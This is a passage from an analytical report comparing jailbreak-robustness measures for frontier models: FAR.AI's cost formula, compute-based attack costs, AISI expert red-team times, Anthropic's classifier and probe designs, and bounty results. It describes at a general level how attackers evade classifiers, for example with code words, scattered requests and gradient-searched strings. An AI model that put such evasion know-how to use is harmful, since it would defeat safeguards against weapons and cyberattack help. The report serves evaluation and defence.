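The price *c* depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on what the developer charges for it. The part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets 8 attempts as a quick test. The attacker reuses those results, so the 4% of candidates that pass get another 95 attempts, which makes the average 8 + 0.04 × 95 = 11.8.

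*N* / *W* is the number of candidates the attacker can expect to try before finding a universal jailbreak. A candidate certain to pass both tests adds 1 to the total weight *W*, and one with a 30% chance adds 0.3. In the example, about 40 of the 1,000 candidates would pass the quick test and 20 of those would pass the full one, so the attacker can expect to find one universal jailbreak in every 50 candidates. The correction for near-duplicates doubles this to 100.

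The expected cost is therefore $0.05 × 11.8 × 50 × 2 = $59. An attacker who skipped the quick test and gave every candidate the full 103 requests would pay $0.05 × 103 × 50 × 2 = $515, assuming the same total weight. The weight would rise a little, because a quick test sometimes rejects a good candidate. Most of the saving comes from giving up early on candidates that don't work.

### Why the full test needs 103 requests

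Eight requests are enough to screen out weak methods, but too few to show that a method is reliable. A method that works 20% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing the quick test, while one that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance. However, a method that works half the time will succeed on six or more of the eight requests in 14% of tests, and so appear to meet FAR.AI's 75% standard for a universal jailbreak.

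Timm and colleagues wanted a sample large enough to distinguish a method with a true success rate of 75% from one with a rate of 85%. They accepted a 5% chance of wrongly approving the weaker method and required an 80% chance of approving the stronger one. A standard approximation gives the sample size:

*K* = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. The square roots measure how much a single yes-or-no result varies at each success rate, and 0.10 is the gap between the two rates. The result rounds up to 103 requests. A smaller gap requires a much larger sample. It takes 441 requests to tell 75% from 80%, and 21 to tell 75% from 95%.

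The cost formula then uses a looser pass mark than this calculation implies. A candidate passes with 78 successes out of 103, which a method with a true rate of exactly 75% would achieve nearly half the time. Limiting wrong approvals to 5% would require a pass mark of about 85. The looser mark increases the total success weight and so somewhat lowers the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak.

### Ten jailbreaks or one jailbreak ten times

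A pool might contain 20 successful candidates that are all variations on one idea. The factor *R* is meant to stop these from making a model look as weak as one with 20 unrelated flaws. FAR.AI compares every pair of candidates by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any block that all the candidates use. For *n* equally promising candidates with an average overlap of *o*, the correction works out as

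*R* = 1 + (*n* − 1)*o*

*R* is 1 if 20 candidates have nothing in common and 20 if they are identical. An average overlap of only about 5% produces the factor of 2 in the example, so the correction matters a lot when there are many successes.

The correction is also debatable, because an attacker drawing at random from a pool with 20 good candidates in 1,000 will need about 50 draws to find one, whether or not the 20 resemble each other. It makes more sense as an allowance for luck, since another attacker's pool might not contain the one idea that works. But the formula's result is then as much a score of how exposed the model is as a forecast of what one attacker would spend.

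### What FAR.AI found

FAR.AI published two kinds of dollar figure. Its headline numbers, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are averages, not results of the formula. FAR.AI divided the amount it spent on its random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, so it must have spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

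The formula produces separate estimates of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in a chosen domain.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
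| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

An entry of ">$14,200" means FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Where it did find some, skipping the quick test would raise the cost estimates to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini.

The choice of metric can change a result severalfold. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports average spending of $24 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the formula gives $206. FAR.AI's actual search also began with a cheap test on eight requests, so the correction for near-duplicates probably explains much of the difference. The $24 is lower than Grok's overall average of $58 because each jailbreak is counted only once in the overall figure, even if it works in several domains.

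The full results contradict FAR.AI's statement in the summary that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain it tested. The random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and a jailbreak counts towards the $58 average even if it works in only one domain.

The claim that costs vary "more than a hundredfold" needs a similar correction. It compares Grok's average of $58 with the $14,200 from the formula. If both numbers come from the formula, the gap between Grok and the two best-defended models is at least 139-fold in chemistry but could be as little as 69-fold in cyber. The difference is still very large, and the true gap may be much larger, because nobody knows how far the real cost exceeds $14,200.

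### Why biology was harder

Biology was the only domain in which the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. A separate FAR.AI test suggests this is because the systems block most biology requests before the model writes anything. When researchers sent each harmful request ten times without a jailbreak, all four systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests this way. Gemini blocked almost nothing in the other domains, and Grok blocked none of the explosives or cyber requests. The companies behind Gemini and Grok seem to have concentrated their classifiers on biology, and their models were cheap to jailbreak in nearly every other domain.

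Safeguards can also make jailbreaks harder without blocking requests before they reach the model. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked fewer than 3% of the chemistry requests at that stage, yet the attacks produced no universal jailbreak in chemistry. Its refusal training or checks on its output must have stopped them.

### How far to trust the dollar amounts

Timm and colleagues recalculated their estimates with different settings. Without a quick test, Grok's median cost across the five domains rose from $164 to $925. With a quick test of three requests instead of eight, it fell to $122. The ranking of the models is much more reliable than any single price, because it stayed the same throughout: Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were out of reach.

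In one of these checks, FAR.AI's estimated cost goes down when the success rate that a universal jailbreak must reach goes up. Fewer candidates meet the higher standard, which should make one harder to find, but the full test needs fewer requests when the required rate is close to 100%, and this second effect is larger. Someone who saw only the dollar figures would conclude that a more reliable jailbreak is easier to get.

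The estimate also depends on what developers charge. If Google halved the price of Gemini, the cost of jailbreaking it would halve too, even with the same safeguards. An expensive model will therefore look better defended than a cheap one that resists attacks equally well.

The figures cover little beyond charges for using the model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an account of an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, describes the cost as under $300 in API credits, which pay for access through the developer's programming interface. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would have to collect the techniques, write software to combine them, and find a way to grade the answers. The researchers therefore recommend using the figures to compare models, and do not offer them as an absolute price for other attackers.

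The formula also leaves out the cost of replacing closed accounts. In the worked example, $59 pays for about 1,180 attempts to get help with something like a chemical weapon. A developer that watches for repeated attempts like these might close the account after a few dozen. The attacker would then need new accounts and perhaps new payment details, which could easily cost more than $59.

### What the $14,200 lower bound means

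If none of the candidates has any chance of passing, the total success weight is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI avoids this with a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a share *p* of all possible candidates would work, the probability that 1,000 random candidates all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.3% and smaller when *p* is higher, so the rule takes 0.3% as the upper limit on *p*. For *n* failures in a row, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which gives the rule its name.

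A thousand failures are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 0.3% of candidates working. FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3% would mean at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

To get a finite cost, FAR.AI sets the total success weight to 3. In the invented example, an attacker who gave every candidate the full test would then expect to try about 333 candidates and spend about $1,700. If the testers had tried 10,000 candidates without success, the same calculation would give $17,000 for the same model. A lower bound of this kind therefore depends partly on how many candidates the testers tried.

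FAR.AI gives the same figure, $14,200, for every model and domain in which no jailbreak succeeded, whether or not the attacker uses a quick test. It does this even though developers charge different prices and a quick test saves a lot of money in other cases. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better defended in biology than Grok 4.5.

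Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that, if a jailbreak exists, an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This claim is too strong, because they calculated the average cost across many attackers. If 0.3% of candidates worked, about one attacker in four would find a universal jailbreak within the first 100 candidates, for less than a third of the average cost.

The bound also covers only attackers who draw static attacks at random from this toolkit. An expert would choose combinations more carefully, although FAR.AI's own expert didn't break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either. A bigger gap is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's $330 adaptive attack raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5% against the Anthropic classifiers of the time, or to 68% with some basic prompting. Both scores fall short of FAR.AI's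 75% standard, and the attack may not work on Fable 5, but it cost about a fortieth of $14,200.

FAR.AI ran the quick test on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, below the high setting it used for Grok and Gemini. This made the attacker's job easier, because models that reason for longer before answering are generally harder to jailbreak. The two models' results therefore don't depend on a setting that favoured them.

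FAR.AI promised to add new models to its leaderboard as they came out, but it does not appear to have published dollar estimates for any model released since July. Gray Swan's rates cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can't substitute for the missing estimates because the two organisations use different attacks and a break in Gray Swan's test need not be a universal jailbreak.

### Counting computation instead

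A discount can lower the price of an attack without the safeguard getting any weaker. In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues proposed measuring an attack by how much computation it requires. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where the strength of a code depends on how much computation it takes to break.

A model with *N* parameters, or weights, performs about 2*NL* operations to read or write *L* tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer. Some attacks also work backwards through the model to calculate how a change in the input would affect the output. This takes about twice as many operations as reading the same text. The researchers add up the operations performed by the target, by any model that helps the attacker, and by a judge model that classifies each answer as harmful or not.

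They then plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation used so far. Their main measure is the amount of computation at which half the requests have succeeded. The experiments covered ten models from three families, allowed up to ten queries per request, and used two public collections of 200 and 100 harmful requests. The researchers ran each combination of model, attack and collection ten times.

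They compared three attacks. The simplest puts the request into stock templates. The second uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The third is a gradient search, which uses the target model's weights to find a string that makes it comply. The table gives some of the results on the larger collection, in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

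| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of safety and instruction training | 52.4 (50%) | Never reached half (42%) | Never reached half (31%) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |
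| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Never reached half (36%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

Against the larger Qwen2.5 model, templates succeeded 94% of the time and gradient search 73%. The gap in computation was much wider, with gradient search needing more than 17 times as much as templates to succeed on half the requests.

Further training sometimes made models easier to break. The developers of Tulu 3 first trained it on example conversations, then on people's preferences between answers, and finally on tasks with checkable results. Breaking the final version with templates took half as much computation as breaking the version from the first stage. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a variant of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, was harder to break by rewriting but easier to break by gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the extra training taught the model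 to recognise attacks in ordinary language, while gradient search finds strings that look nothing like it. The SafeRL model's protection also varied by topic. With templates, getting harassment out of it took about five times as much computation as getting help with cybercrime.

Much of the apparent safety of larger models on this measure comes from the way the researchers count. Gradient search needed 20 times as much computation against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the same number of attack steps takes about 15 times as much computation. Only the further increase of about a third can reflect greater resistance. For templates, the computation rose only 2.8-fold.

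The absolute totals may also be unreliable. By the researchers' formula, their judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens at a time, should use about 32 trillion operations for each answer, but several of the published totals are smaller than that. Comparisons between attacks on the same model are more reliable, as long as the researchers counted operations the same way for every attack.

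Computation may not be what limits an attacker on a hosted frontier model. The experiments used small open-weight models with no separate classifiers, and none of the attacks targeted a particular defence. Even gradient search took only three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. But it needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't run it directly on a hosted model. When the researchers developed attack strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on the larger Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a hosted model, the strings worked on 15% of requests, and extra computation soon stopped helping.

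## How long experts take to break current systems

An outsider who can't calculate an attack from a model's weights has to find one through experience and trial and error. The UK AI Security Institute employs specialists to do this. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and the Institute has published how long some of the searches took.

### Expert time by model, domain and company

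The Institute measures how long a red teamer takes to find a method that reliably gets forbidden information out of a model, with answers about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. In its best-known comparison, red teamers tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took more than seven hours. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

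The table adds two comparisons from Davies, including the gap between biology and other harms mentioned earlier.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart (biology) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harms against biology | 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

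Public impressions of jailbreaking conflict so much because safeguards are harder to break in some domains than in others. A developer can truthfully report that its model is hard to break, usually referring to biology, even if someone posts a screenshot of the same model writing something vile, usually on another subject, an hour after release.

The forty-fold difference in the first row partly reflects two different kinds of work. For the earlier system, the tester looked up and applied a publicly known weakness, while for the later one, the tester had to invent a method. A developer would therefore raise the expert time a great deal just by fixing publicly known weaknesses. That would still be worth doing, since most people who want a jailbreak can only look one up.

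These figures come from a handful of models and one team of testers. The Institute gives a single time for each search and doesn't indicate how much another expert's time might differ. The two systems in the first row may also come from different companies, in which case the comparison reflects differences between developers as much as progress over six months. Davies calls expert time a rough metric. The testers also keep improving their methods, so seven hours of their work in 2025 was probably a stronger attack than seven hours in 2024.

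The *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates from December 2025 and doesn't appear to have a second edition, but the Institute (AISI) has released separate findings on individual models in 2026.

### Capability and effort

More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak in a public competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models with many kinds of malicious request. Some people had expected jailbreaks to disappear as models became smart enough to notice manipulation. The Institute compared how often a selection of the attacks worked on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so a linear fit accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies acknowledges the improvement, but it is tiny compared with a forty-fold difference in expert time.

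Capability correlates only weakly with robustness. The Institute instead attributes robustness to the effort and money that developers put into building, testing and deploying safeguards. It bases this on its work with the companies, not on measurements of their spending. The best support is the second row of the table. A model's capability doesn't change with the topic of a request, so it can't explain the thirty-fold difference between questions about pathogens and other questions, whereas the developer did build extra defences for biology.

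The wide gap between the four frontier models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* fits this explanation too.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has published more than any other developer about what such an effort involves. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of its system, which starts with a "constitution", here a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the list permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes a large number of requests and answers on both sides of the line. Anthropic translates some of these into other languages, rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains two classifiers on the whole collection, one for requests and one for answers. Harmless queries from a contractor help the classifiers learn what not to block.

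This method lets Anthropic update the safeguard quickly. If attackers find a new trick, Anthropic can add it to the constitution or the examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

Anthropic tested its classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. That is about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance.

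### What the 2026 version changed

The first version had a structural weakness because it judged the request and the answer separately. Attackers learned to scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or to have the model answer in code words. An answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless if the classifier doesn't also get the message where the user set up the code.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it. The exchange classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run than the pair. To reduce the compute, the researchers added a smaller classifier that reads everything first and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to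 the larger classifier, so the researchers could set the first stage to flag anything remotely suspicious.

In the final version, the first stage is not a separate model at all. It is a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads Claude's internal signals while Claude is writing. For each token, it calculates

*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the list of numbers inside the model at that moment, *W* is the list of weights the probe learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each internal number by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the internal numbers anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with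 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently, so a naive method would train the probe to flag innocent openings. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. This focuses training on the passage where a harmful exchange becomes clearly harmful, and heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless exchanges. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

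When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination worked better than either alone because the two make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal signals than its words.

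The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. A universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight in that much detail.

| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
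|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier with a cheap first screen | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 |
| Probe with a classifier (production version) | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 |

The clearest achievement is the reduction in extra computing, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. The improvement in overblocking is smaller than it looks. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older system that Cunningham and colleagues ran for comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that system, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

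### The bounty trials

Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack these systems. The system they attacked and the criteria for success differed between trials.

| Trial | Effort | Bar for a universal jailbreak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bounty, prototype classifiers | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | One method, detailed answers to all ten questions | None |
| February 2025 public challenge | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | One method, detailed answers to all eight questions | One, plus one borderline |
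| Bounty on the production version of the 2026 system | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | One method, all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | None |

The 2024 bounty lasted two months and offered up to $15,000. Participants could use any technique against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody got all ten answers with a single method. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic considered it impractical to deploy. It built a lighter version and at first tested it only with automated attacks. The 3,000 hours are therefore evidence about the prototype, which was never released to ordinary users.

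In its public challenge, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, then four entrants cleared all eight questions on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another's was borderline because the attacker had to feed the model parts of the last answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced the prizes only on the third day, so it is hard to tell whether the late successes came from accumulated effort or from the money.

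Participants got feedback from an automated grader on whether each answer was detailed enough. The grader sometimes refused to grade a submission, including about 10% of the time on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that only 0.26% of results would have changed with a better grader, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short.

Anthropic (2025) followed this with an invitation-only bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ended in May 2025 and paid up to $25,000. The first row of the earlier table probably reflects this programme, since those classifiers guarded the same model. Red teamers found four universal jailbreaks and reported that each took 27 hours on average. One universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours of work, defeated the exchange classifier that came next.

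By then the red teamers had had a lot of practice, and Anthropic made the later trials easier in some ways. It gave participants old test questions and their grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They still found only one high-risk jailbreak in the production version, and it took 30 hours to find.

That is a good result, but the numbers are too small to show that the production version is more robust than its predecessors. If it were as weak as the version in the first row, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it were only as strong as the version just before it, the chance of one or none would have been close to 50%. A system as weak as the first would also have shown no universal jailbreak in about a third of such trials. These calculations assume that queries are independent and that attackers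 are equally good in every trial. The later attackers had more help, so the real improvement may be larger than the counts suggest.

The result also depends on a strict standard. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but they report finding none because no attack got answers to all eight. The one high-risk jailbreak got answers to at least six, which meets both their definition and FAR.AI's 75% threshold, so the count for the production version should probably be one.

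### Fable 5 before its release

The trials described so far tested questions and answers about weapons. When Anthropic prepared to release Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it worried more about cyberattacks, in which a model may have to carry out a long series of actions. Its *System Card* (2026) describes realistic tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would mean the safeguards had worked, not that the task was too hard. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal if it unlocked most or all cyber tasks.

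Most of the outside attackers did not test Fable 5 itself. In Gray Swan's public bounty, people attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were simpler ones with legitimate uses. In a private bounty on Fable 5, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which cites over 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. A reader could easily take that to mean 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5.

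Anthropic also cautions that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. The company's own automated red teamer, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusals, could do both. It had up to 400 turns to talk the target model through each of the shorter tasks. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of them and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%.

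Professional testers did better than the public, though none broke everything. Trajectory Labs found one strategy that got Opus 4.8, with Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It developed the strategy on an earlier version and took five days to adapt it to the final one. Another five days with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the Institute's automated attack, produced some individual answers but no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.

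An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single requests. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, testing the same final safeguards, took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. A test limited to known jailbreaks would have missed this weakness. After about two more days, the experts could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not a whole long task reliably. The Institute was still working on this when Fable 5 came out.

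Whether the Institute's method counts as universal depends on which tasks it has to unlock. It didn't unlock long cyberattacks, so it didn't meet Anthropic's standard. It might have passed in a trial like the 2024 bounty, where success meant getting answers to a list of questions. Anthropic's standard is reasonable for cyberattacks, since someone who gets isolated answers still has much of the work to do. But because that standard is harder to meet, "no universal jailbreak" was a weaker claim in June 2026 than in 2024.

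Fable 5's safeguards also block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic intends them to block penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their own systems, and most exploit development until it can better recognise trusted users. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from an earlier model's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5 refuses security professionals.

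Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to the Fable 5.1 system card. Earlier tests are relevant to Fable 5.1 but don't transfer completely, because a probe reads the internal signals of one model and a new model needs a new probe. This is also why Anthropic cautions that the safeguards on Opus 4.8 were not identical to Fable 5's.

### OpenAI's models in 2026

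In 2026, the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't confirm that the final version was any better, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

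The Institute warns against comparing the six hours for GPT-5.5 with the more than two days without full success for Fable 5. It had to adapt its methods to long tasks while testing Fable 5, and says that the time it spent there does not measure how robust the model is compared with others. The difference in outcome still suggests that Fable 5 may be harder to jailbreak, because the testers got complete multi-step attacks from GPT-5.5 and only fragments from Fable 5.

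GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of testing before its launch. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised the model's system card, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours, and these jailbreaks didn't noticeably reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI reproduced and countered each one, but the Institute expected further red teaming to find similar methods. OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years.

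This history matters for interpreting FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol. By then OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses the Institute reported, and the released model resisted a large library of static attacks. People who could revise their methods had broken the earlier versions every time they tried.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. The OpenAI system card credits new safety training and says the company tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, then attacked it with its latest automated red teamers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests from human red teamers while refusing fewer harmless ones. The tests against old jailbreaks show that OpenAI's earlier fixes still work, which matters because new training can bring back old vulnerabilities,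 but they don't measure how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak. The six hours on GPT-5.5 remains the most informative public figure on that for an OpenAI model.

### Does surviving many hours make a system secure?

Taken at face value, a long trial without a break limits how easy a jailbreak can be to find. The rule of three, which FAR.AI applied to failed attacks, also works for hours. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, we can be 95% confident that people find them less often than once every 580 hours or so. That is about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person, or under a month for four. The result is therefore consistent with a jailbreak that a small, committed group could find within a few months, even if 1,736 hours sounds like near-invulnerability in a press release.

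Even this limit assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, regardless of who works it or what they did before. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours of sustained work by one person. A hundred people who each give up after ten hours would log 1,000 hours and find nothing. Active participants averaged 16 hours in the 2024 bounty and 11 in the public challenge, while universal jailbreaks of the 2025 classifiers took an average of 27 hours. A few enthusiasts no doubt worked much longer, but a large part of each total must have come from people who stopped before they had much chance of success.

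The hours also come from people of very unequal skill. Only four of the 339 entrants in the public challenge cleared all eight questions. The winning team had two members, who would have spent 336 hours between them if both had worked day and night for the whole week. The collective total of 3,700 hours is therefore at least 11 times what they spent finding the jailbreak.

Low pay may deter the experts whose attempts would be most informative. If one person had won the full $15,000 in 2024, the prize would have come to about $5 for each hour of the participants' combined work. Skilled professionals can earn far more elsewhere, with guaranteed pay. Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5 was so difficult that the company started paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

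Some features of the trials make attacks easier than they would be in real life. Anthropic points out that its automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a chemical weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. This is a fair point for chemistry and biology, but a much weaker one for cyberattacks, because an attacker can run the code and see whether it works. Bounty participants also have permission to attack, so they don't have to worry about losing their accounts.

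The hours come from tests of different systems, so their total would not describe any one of them. Anthropic's trials covered a prototype, several redesigns and an older model with borrowed safeguards, and the company changed Fable 5's classifiers again within weeks of release. Each change may fix some vulnerabilities and introduce others. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that ordinary software bugs can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

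A footnote in their paper gives a direct counterexample. The third version in the table, the exchange classifier with a cheap first screen, went through 569,000 bounty queries without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty then found several, using substantial effort and automated tools. The production version has gone through about a third as many queries. The paper reports no similar failure for it, but the same kind of bounty had already missed the universal jailbreaks in the third version.

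Surviving 1,000 hours of attempts still shows that a system resists casual attackers and well-known tricks, and that it can't be broken in ten minutes. Long trials would be more informative if developers published how long each serious participant worked, including those who failed. Ten experts who each gave up after 100 hours would be much stronger evidence than 100 beginners who each gave up after ten hours, though both total 1,000 hours.

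### The developers' reply

In its June statement on Fable 5, Anthropic said that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present, and it doesn't claim that its hours of testing prove a system secure. It aims for any jailbreak to either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find, with monitoring to catch the ones that work. In the system card, Anthropic says it expects the cyber classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack" by the best red teamers, and promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

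Trajectory Labs' five days and the Institute's partial success after more than two days roughly support this modest claim. But the claim is far weaker than "thousands of hours" suggests to a casual reader, since several days of work by a top expert might come to 50 or 100 hours.

The reply makes safety depend largely on how quickly developers fix jailbreaks, and less on the classifiers. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the public challenge so that people could attack a fixed target, and says that in real use it would investigate anyone who repeatedly triggered them. OpenAI likewise says it reproduces, counters and retests jailbreaks as people report them. Testers share their methods, usually with full transcripts, but a criminal who finds a jailbreak has every reason to keep it secret, so the developer has to find it in the traffic. Anthropic now keeps Fable 5 customers' data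 for 30 days partly for this purpose, and admits that the policy has damaged goodwill among customers.

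## Why skill matters, and whether it can be replaced

Most of the universal jailbreaks described so far came from people who attack AI systems professionally or as a serious hobby. Someone who wants to cause harm may have neither their skill nor any training in biology or hacking. How well safeguards stop such a person depends on whether they can make up for both gaps in some other way.

### Two kinds of expertise

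A good jailbreaker knows how safeguards fail, including which disguised requests a model tends to answer and what a classifier tends to miss. A microbiologist or malware author knows the subject, so they can tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. Anthropic's draft severity scale treats these two kinds of skill separately. Capability gain refers to expertise in the subject, while ease of weaponization refers to skill with language models, and a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

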